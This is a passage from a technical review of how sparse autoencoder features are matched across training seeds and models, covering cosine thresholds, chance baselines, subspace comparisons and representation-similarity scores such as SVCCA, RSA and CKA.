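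The candidate count matters little because it enters through a logarithm. Comparing every feature in one random dictionary of this size with every feature in another makes 268 million pairs, and the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.22. The probability that a single random direction reaches a cosine of 0.7 with a given feature is below $10^{-100}$, so chance alignment between uniformly random directions does not explain a match at 0.7 in a model this wide.

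The number of dimensions matters much more. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on 128-dimensional layers of networks that solve physics equations. Across SAE seeds, the average matched cosine was between 0.33 and 0.37. For random directions at this size, the formula gives 0.31 and a more exact calculation gives about 0.27, so chance accounts for most of that average. Only 1–2% of the features had a match with a cosine above 0.7.

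### Why real dictionaries need their own baseline

Learned directions don't fill the space evenly, although the formula assumes they do. If all 16,384 directions in each of two dictionaries lay within the same 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best chance match would rise from 0.14 to about 0.5. Real dictionaries are less concentrated. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate that the decoder directions of GPT-2 features that rarely recur across seeds occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for features that nearly always recur.

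The shared average direction that Brzozowski and Chung identified has a larger effect. If two otherwise unrelated directions each have a cosine of 0.6 with it, their cosine with each other will be about $0.6^2 = 0.36$.

The remedy is to run the same matching procedure on dictionaries that have no features in common, as an empirical baseline. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries before matching them. The rotation preserves every angle within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other, and no pair then reached 0.7. But the rotation also moves that dictionary's crowded regions away from the other's, so the test doesn't show how well unrelated features would match in a region where both dictionaries are crowded.

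A better control would keep the uneven shape of the activations but remove the features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained one set of control SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and another set with decoder directions frozen at their random initial values. Li used these controls to judge the effects of removing features, but they would work equally well for judging cosines. If features from SAEs trained on real activations matched features from SAEs trained on the Gaussian vectors with a cosine of 0.5, then the same cosine between features from two real dictionaries would be no evidence of a shared feature.

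### Matches do not chain together

Suppose A, B and C are directions in one plane, at 0°, 45° and 90°. A and B have a cosine of 0.707, and so do B and C. If two directions match when their cosine is at least 0.7, both pairs match, but A and C are perpendicular. "The same feature", defined this way, is therefore not transitive, unlike ordinary sameness.

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, a 2019 blog post, sets out the general rule. If $a$ is the angle between A and B, and $b$ the angle between B and C, the angle $c$ between A and C is at most $a + b$, and the spherical law of cosines gives it exactly:

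$$\cos c = \cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b \cos \gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the angle at B between the arc to A and the arc to C. In the example $\gamma$ is 180°, because A and C lie on opposite sides of B. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated deviations from B would usually be nearly perpendicular. The second term is then close to zero, and the cosine between A and C is roughly the product of the other two cosines. Two links with cosine 0.7 therefore typically give a cosine of about 0.49 between A and C, which is also too low to count as a match. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 between A and C, both links would need a cosine of at least 0.92.

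This becomes a practical problem when a study involves more than two dictionaries. "Found in all nine SAEs" could mean that all 36 pairs of directions match, or only that eight directions match the ninth. Lim and colleagues use the weaker definition. They choose one SAE as an anchor and require each of its features to have a match in every other SAE, so the matches may be far from each other.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare SAEs of different sizes and link every pair of features whose similarity is above the threshold. They then swap each connected group between SAEs as a unit, so they don't have to decide which feature corresponds to which. However, a connected group may contain perpendicular directions.

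### Choosing each feature's partner

An SAE's features have no natural order, so researchers must pair features across two SAEs before applying the tolerance. The simplest method matches each feature in the first dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the second and allows repeats. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

Here is an invented example with two features in each dictionary:

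| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

With repeats allowed, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.20, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The one-to-one rule selects the pairing with the higher total, even though A1 is closer to B1 than to B2. With a tolerance of 0.85, allowing repeats gives two matches and the one-to-one rule gives one.

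In large dictionaries of equal size, it has made little difference whether matches must be one-to-one or can repeat. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matches overlapped by 97.8%. Allowing repeats also takes much less computation.

The choice between one-to-one assignment and allowing repeats matters more when dictionaries differ in size. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the same layer of GPT-2 small. One-to-one assignment could match at most half of the larger dictionary, however similar the two were. With repeats allowed, 657 of the 1,536 features still had no close counterpart. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. In other cases, several specific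 features in the larger dictionary match one broad feature in the smaller. Allowing repeats includes all of them in the count, but the count then depends on which dictionary the search starts from.

The Hungarian algorithm assigns every feature a partner, even one that has no real counterpart. Paulo and Belrose guard against this by requiring the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that a high decoder cosine shows that two features write in similar directions, but not that they are active on the same tokens. The encoder matching adds information about this because encoder directions help determine when a feature is active, although activations also depend on the encoder's offsets and, in some SAEs, on competition between features.

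This stricter rule can change a result completely. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs from three seeds on images of handwritten digits. In one common configuration, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed, but only 1.7% passed the test of Paulo and Belrose. (Jedryszek and Crook also ignore the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is questionable for SAEs, whose features can add their directions but never subtract them.)

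### How often features recur across seeds

Paulo and Belrose got their 42% figure for Pythia-160m from two SAEs with 32,768 features each. They trained both on the output of a feedforward layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This figure fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

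In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the amount of training data by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors, one per token, and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, they tested standard ReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one. In the table, "same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "strict match" also requires both cosines to be at least 0.7.

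| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5M | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25M | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50M | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5M | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25M | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50M | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 50 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't imply that an SAE has converged on particular features.

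The "same partner" column is harder to interpret, because much of the early agreement could be left over from initialisation. At 5 million tokens, the average matched decoder cosine for BatchTopK was 0.45, far above the 0.1 or less that random directions would reach in a model this wide. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that recognisable counterparts emerge before closely aligned ones, but the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Of the three matched pairs they describe in detail, two have the same position in both dictionaries (features 2782 and 1507). With thousands of features and independent random starts, even one such match would be very unlikely. One of these two pairs has an average alignment below 0.2, as a faint trace of a shared start would produce, although both of its labels mention mathematical expressions.

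It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data. Ghosh and colleagues state that they fixed the number of optimisation steps and that training used each activation once. These statements conflict, because with their batch size of 2,048, one pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. If each SAE made a single pass, longer training may explain part of the improvement.

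To measure the effect of longer training, Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the middle layer of Pythia-70m. They used three seeds for each of three values of $k$ and saved checkpoints from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. They called a feature stable if its best decoder match reached 0.7 in both of the other seeds. At 1 billion tokens, 64% of features were stable for $k = 64$ and 56% for $k = 128$, but only 3.4% for $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of the features never fired, but this explains only part of the low stability, because only 16% of the features that did fire were stable.

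Their main question was whether statistics from a single SAE could predict which features would recur. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They scored predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. At $k = 64$, crowding scored 0.816, firing frequency scored 0.610, and a classifier using six statistics scored 0.869.

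Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while the directions found in a crowded region could vary between seeds. A feature in a crowded region also has more candidates nearby, so it could pass a 46° tolerance by matching the wrong one. To check this, they correlated the activations of matched features on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. Agreement was also highest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that most of their matches at this tolerance are real, at least in how the features respond to text. But all their SAEs saw the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

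Jedryszek and Crook found a much lower figure in the same layer of the same model. Fewer than 10% of the features in their ordinary TopK SAEs had a decoder match above 0.7. Their dictionaries were larger, at 16,384 features, but training length may matter more. Among the SAE features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million training tokens to 76% at 1 billion. The percentage of shared features therefore depends as much on how the SAEs were trained as on the model.

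Jedryszek and Crook also tried to improve stability through weight regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Among features that remained in use, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features at $k = 40$. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the fraction, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary, since smaller dictionaries overlap more anyway. They did not test this by training an ordinary SAE of the reduced size.

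### When matching should succeed

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when two SAEs should learn the same features. Take one SAE trained on $N$ activations and another trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. To measure how far apart their dictionaries are, scale all decoder directions to length 1, put them in the columns of matrices $D$ and $D'$, and find the reordering $P$ that brings the matrices closest:

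$$d_D = \min_P \lVert D - D'P \rVert.$$

The same formula with encoder directions gives $d_E$. The theorem states that, for any fixed $q$ above zero, both distances tend to zero in probability as $N$ grows. It needs four assumptions:

1. **Common objective.** Both SAEs have the same architecture, loss and data distribution.
2. **Statistical consistency.** With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution, uniformly over all settings of the weights.
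3. **Successful optimisation.** Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. **Identifiability.** Every SAE that achieves the lowest loss on the whole distribution has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order. Any other set of directions is separated from these by a definite margin.

The first two assumptions imply that both samples approximate the same loss, and the third that both SAEs are close to minimisers of that loss. The fourth ensures that all the minimisers share one set of directions, so the two SAEs must be close to each other.

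The most important assumption is identifiability, which means that there is a single best dictionary to find. It can fail, for example, when activations are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE has four features spaced 90° apart. Rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves the loss unchanged, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good, however much data there is. Two training runs would end at unrelated rotations. Yet every direction in one dictionary would lie within 45° of a direction in the other, with a cosine of at least 0.707. A cosine tolerance of 0.7 would count all four features as shared, even though their orientation is arbitrary.

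When real SAEs disagree, we can't tell from the theorem which assumption failed. Paulo and Belrose blame optimisation, because the loss has many local minima and different seeds settle in different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features span reproducible subspaces, which suggests that identifiability failed instead. More data alone would not solve either problem.

The theorem does not help to choose a tolerance either. If its assumptions hold, every cosine will eventually exceed any threshold below 1. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to predict the cosine after 50 million tokens. According to a corollary, the encoder and decoder matchings can also agree on a partner while the cosines are still low.

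### What would justify a threshold

The 0.7 threshold is used largely by convention. Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov and colleagues, who took it from Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues chose it for a narrower purpose. They added features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features whose best match was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, which suggests that they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Features above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and based both values on exploratory analysis, so the original evidence doesn't support one threshold for every model.

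Paulo and Belrose had a different reason for their cutoff of 0.7. Their matched cosines formed a high cluster and a low one, and a threshold between the two separates them with few errors. But the average alignment was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed, so a cutoff of 0.7 is close to the average of the higher group and probably excludes many of its members. A lower cutoff might separate the groups better.

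Examples of labels can make a threshold look more natural than it is. In a table from Paulo and Belrose, a pair with an alignment of 0.75 has matching labels about percentage signs, while a pair at 0.44 has one label about legal citations and another about punctuation. But they looked for pairs above 0.7 in which both labels scored well as descriptions, and pairs below 0.7 in which the first label scored well and the second badly. That selection suits their purpose of showing that features without a partner can still be interpretable, but it means the examples can't show that meaning changes at 0.7.

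A cosine threshold is better justified when it predicts something other than cosine, as in the activation check by Lim and colleagues. Li goes further and fits thresholds to the results of removing features from an image model, which gives 0.96 for decoder directions and 0.71 for encoder directions. The decoder threshold allows an angle of only 16°, compared with the usual 46°. Thresholds fitted this way depend on the outcome a researcher wants to predict, so a cosine high enough to suggest that two features respond similarly may be too low to predict that they have the same effect.

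The percentage of shared features can change greatly with the threshold, so a study should report it across a range of thresholds. Two baselines would make the results easier to interpret. The score of dictionaries with no features in common, such as those trained on Gaussian vectors, shows how much agreement to expect by chance. The score of two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shows how much agreement the method can find when the underlying model is identical.

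The second reference matters most when the dictionaries come from different models, because every source of error lowers the cosine. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m, the average best-match cosine between seeds was 0.79. If an alignment map between two models also turns each direction by 37°, that error alone would reduce the cosine to 0.8. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected cosine for a shared feature is about $0.79 \times 0.8 = 0.63$, and a tolerance of 0.7 would reject it.

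## Features that match only as groups

Changing the tolerance does not help when a feature's counterpart in the other dictionary is a group of features. One SAE may use three features where another uses one, or two SAEs may represent the same part of the space with different axes. One-to-one matching can record either case as disagreement, even if the two dictionaries carry the same information.

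### Two pairs of axes in one plane

Suppose one dictionary has features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another has the same pair rotated by 45°, along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. In the first dictionary, the vector $(3, 1)$ is 3 units of one feature and 1 unit of the other. In the second, it is 2.83 units and 1.41 units. Either pair can reconstruct any vector in the plane, if we ignore the rule that SAE activations cannot be negative. Yet no feature in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature in the other.

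A tolerance of 0.7 would barely accept these matches, and the problem gets worse with more dimensions. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be arranged so that the cosine between any axis in one set and any axis in the other is 0.5 or −0.5. In 16 dimensions, these cosines can all be 0.25 or −0.25. One-to-one matching would then find no shared features, even though both sets span the same space.

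Sparsity could make two SAEs agree on the axes. If most inputs lie along $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, the first dictionary needs one active feature per input and the second needs two, so training favours the first. If the inputs spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary has an advantage, as with the four features on a circle.

### Principal angles between subspaces

The linear combinations of a group of feature vectors form a subspace. Principal angles compare two subspaces, regardless of which axes are used to describe each one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair. Later angles are found the same way, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

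To calculate the angles, take matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. For the two pairs of axes above,

$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry has an absolute value of 0.71, but both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are 0° and the subspaces are identical. The floor and a wall of a room, which share only the line where they meet, have principal angles of 0° and 90°.

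Subspace comparisons need a chance baseline, because large subspaces of the same space must overlap. A dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions normally spans the whole space, so the principal angles between any two such dictionaries would all be zero. Two 460-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least 152 dimensions. On average, a random $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space captures a share $r/d$ of any direction's squared length. Agreement between subspaces is therefore informative only when the groups span a small part of the space or the agreement clearly exceeds $r/d$.

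### Unstable features in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues used subspaces to find out why some SAE features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. They then took one SAE as an anchor and measured, for each of its features, the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. This fraction is the feature's reappearance probability.

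The average was about 0.75, but features varied widely. About 52% were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were in between.

These shares depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| SAE type | Active features per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
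| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Among TopK SAEs, instability rises with the number of active features. This fits the plane example, where sparsity is the only reason to prefer one pair of axes. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. When the team repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, so the recurring features depend on what the model learned.

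Unstable features also matter less to the model. They are active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and respond more often to fragments of words, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word. The team removed either a random set of stable features or a set of unstable features four times as large from the SAE's reconstruction, then passed the result back into GPT-2. The larger set more than offsets the unstable features' lower frequency. Removing the unstable features changed the explained variance only slightly and the next-token loss modestly, while removing the smaller set of stable features did much more damage.

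Features that vary between seeds can still help with reconstruction, so they aren't necessarily noise. The team built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained them briefly. These SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some of their features became less reproducible during this training.

### Does the group recur when its members don't?

To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable decoder directions from one SAE and found the $r$ perpendicular axes that capture most of their squared length. These axes captured almost as much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable directions as that SAE's own best $r$ axes did. The unstable directions of the two SAEs therefore occupy roughly the same region, even though individual directions rarely recur.

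The region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would capture about 60% of any direction. Only the agreement at small $r$ is therefore informative. The shape of the activations could also explain some of the agreement, since SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance might share a subspace too.

A second test avoids part of this difficulty. The team trained a classifier to predict from a decoder direction alone whether a feature is unstable, and applied it to an SAE from another seed. It did almost as well there as on the SAE it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features that are flagged, was about 0.67–0.73 depending on the definition of unstable. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in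 a different part of the space from other features, and that part is roughly the same in each run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model to test whether a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability. The model has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

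The team interprets this as different choices of axes within a shared subspace, but that can't fully explain the result in the synthetic model. If an SAE had 20 directions at random angles in the plane, the chance that none of them lay within 45° of a given direction would be about 0.3%. Almost every feature would then have a match at 0.7, whichever axes each seed produced. A rate as low as 0.25 means that many of the learned directions point partly out of the plane, or that only a few lie in it.

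The true directions were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points with exactly one active unstable feature and added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error. Clustering the resulting vectors gave directions much closer to the true ones. This method works only because the number of true features is known. Retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve the reconstruction. They also acknowledge that their results do not prove that this mechanism causes every unstable feature in real models.

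### Features that split and combine

Dictionary size also changes the features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs do not find such a set.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower features in a larger one. For example, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features in this way.

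Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small SAE can learn six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can instead learn nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty. If each direction has length 1, the penalty for a blue square is $1 + 1 = 2$ with separate "blue" and "square" features, but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the combined feature.

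The "blue square" direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with both "blue" and "square", so it would narrowly match each of them at a tolerance of 0.7. If it also included a third property, such as size, its cosine with each part would be $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, and it would match none of them. Comparing subspaces avoids this problem. The nine combined features span a five-dimensional subspace of the six-dimensional space spanned by the colours and shapes, so all five principal angles between the two are zero.

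To look for combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from an average of four pieces, chosen from 2,304. The pieces of the Albert Einstein direction include ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the pieces resembled features in a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

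This is good evidence that many features in large SAEs are at least partly combinations. But the pieces explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a feature such as "Einstein" may also contain something that its pieces lack. Leask and colleagues studied SAEs on only two language models and leave open whether canonical features exist. When features from different models fail to match, the reason may be only that their SAEs divide the same information at different levels of detail.

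### Comparing the arrangement of paired features

Researchers can also compare how whole sets of features are arranged. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features from different models have similar relations to one another, even if the features themselves are not copies. They worked as follows:

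1. Run both models on the same text and pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
2. Discard pairs whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose correlation is below 0.1. Keep only pairs that share a word among their five strongest activations.
3. Discard cases where several features have the same partner.
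4. Stack the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, so that row $i$ of each comes from the same pair.
5. Score the similarity of the two matrices, then shuffle the pairings and score them again as a chance baseline.

The scores don't require an alignment map. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the directions in which the rows of each matrix vary most. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate most strongly across the $n$ pairs. It repeats this step for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations to get the score. If the columns are centred, the correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces.

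Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. For each model, it lists the distance between every two features:

$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert.$$

RSA then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares their rank orders. If "king" is closer to "queen" than to "carrot" in both models, this counts as agreement, whatever the actual distances are.

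The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Middle layers generally scored highest in both the Gemma and Pythia models. The first layer of each model did not pass the chance test.

### How much the filters and the sample matter

Filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs, and between 10% and 30% in most comparisons. A score of 0.70 therefore applies to only perhaps 3,000 of the 16,384 features in each Gemma SAE. The filters also favor pairs that agree, because each pair must share a word and meet a minimum correlation.

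Shuffling tests whether the pairing matters within the selected set, and it clearly does. But the test does not distinguish a detailed resemblance from a coarse one. The true pairing would still beat a random one if both models only separated features about sport from features about cooking.

Lan and colleagues ran a stricter test on groups of features with related meanings, which they call semantic subspaces. They chose each group's features by searching for keywords, such as "rage" for emotions, among the tokens that activated each feature most strongly. They then shuffled the feature pairings only within each group. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each comparison, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

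| Group | Pythia-70m and 160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

These results are unlikely to be due to chance, except for countries in the Gemma models (21 features, p = 0.07). So the resemblance goes beyond separating broad topics. The groups are small, though, and several features can respond to the same word. In the Pythia-70m emotions group, four of the 24 features respond to "free" and four to "pain". If both models place features for the same word close together, that alone would raise the score above the shuffled baseline.

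The scores can also be sensitive to the filters. For one pair of Pythia layers, discarding features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The evidence for using the punctuation filter is stronger. In a comparison of two SAEs on one small model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

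The Gemma features were paired using only 22,500 tokens. A feature that is active on 0.2% of tokens would appear about 45 times, and one that is active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice. With thousands of candidates, a feature seen twice can easily be paired with one that correlates highly with it by chance. Such errors should usually lower the final scores, because wrong pairs resemble shuffled ones. The small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.70. Using 90,000 tokens for the Pythia models gave similar results apart from one layer. But the method provides little information about rare features.

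### Why SVCCA and RSA disagree

SVCCA is a less strict test than RSA. Once the directions to keep have been chosen, stretching or skewing them does not change the SVCCA score, whereas any change in the order of the distances affects the RSA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the same point about regression, which can remove differences between models that RSA retains. A high SVCCA score with a low RSA score therefore suggests that the paired features are related by a linear map that changes their angles, but is weaker evidence that they share a shape.

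An RSA score of 0.195 between two models of different sizes seems fairly close to the most the method can detect, because two much more similar models scored only 0.25. Lan and colleagues got that score by comparing Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version, which differs from it only by some further training. SVCCA for these models was 0.84, but RSA was low even though about half the feature pairs survived the filters.

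High-dimensional geometry probably contributes to the low ceiling. Most pairs of unit vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are close to $\sqrt{2}$ and their rank order depends on tiny differences. Spearman correlation gives these distances as much weight as the few between closely related features. A score limited to each feature's nearest neighbours would test local arrangement more directly.

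Different SAEs for the same model can also score low. Two SAEs on Pythia-70m that differed only in their seed had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers. These SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and their low quality probably explains much of the low score.

The results support weak universality for a minority of features, mainly common ones that respond to recognisable words. A linear map predicts the arrangement of these features in one model fairly well from their arrangement in another, but this provides little evidence about the features that the filters removed.

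### Whole-layer scores and superposition

One can also compare the layers' activations directly, without SAEs, and a common score for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA centres the activations and makes a table of the inner products between the activations for every two inputs. The score is the cosine between the two models' tables, with each table treated as one long vector. RSA can also compare inputs in this way.

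Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that superposition distorts these scores. They write a layer's vector as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the values of $n$ features and the columns of $A$ are the features' directions in $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, then with enough inputs both CKA and RSA approach

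$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $G$ is the inner product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$. The scores therefore depend on which features overlap in each model, as well as on which features the models have.

In an invented example, two networks each store the same four features in a plane, along the directions north, south, east and west. The first places "French" opposite "code" and "poetry" opposite "sport", while the second places "French" opposite "poetry" and "code" opposite "sport". Both networks represent all four features without confusion as long as only one is active at a time, yet the formula gives the pair a score of 0.5. Two other networks store four features each along four perpendicular directions but have only three features in common. This pair scores higher, at 0.75, even though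 it shares fewer features.

Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. They also calculated that if two networks pack the same $n$ features into $m$ dimensions independently at random, the score is about $m/(m+n)$. For 16,384 features in 512 dimensions, that is about 0.03.

In such cases, a linear comparison may fail to find features that are still present. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

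Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether SAEs can undo the effect. They trained pairs of small networks, differing only in their seed, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the score sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it in those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

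The evidence from large networks is weaker. For most of the image-model pairs and layers that Liu and colleagues tested, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did. But they trained the two SAEs together, with an objective that favored features that could reconstruct the other model's activations. That training alone could explain the better prediction, even if superposition had hidden no agreement.

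It is also uncertain how much superposition distorts the score in practice. If one model's directions are a rotation of the other's, $G$ does not change and superposition does not lower the score. Two models trained on similar data may well pack their features in related ways. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports RSA scores of about 0.82 between image models from different families, far above what independent random packing would give.

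### The dispute over large-scale convergence

Researchers also use whole-layer scores in a dispute about whether models converge as they grow. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, approach a shared representation of the world (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). Using 1,024 pairs of images and captions, they measured how much an item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model overlapped with those in a language model. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

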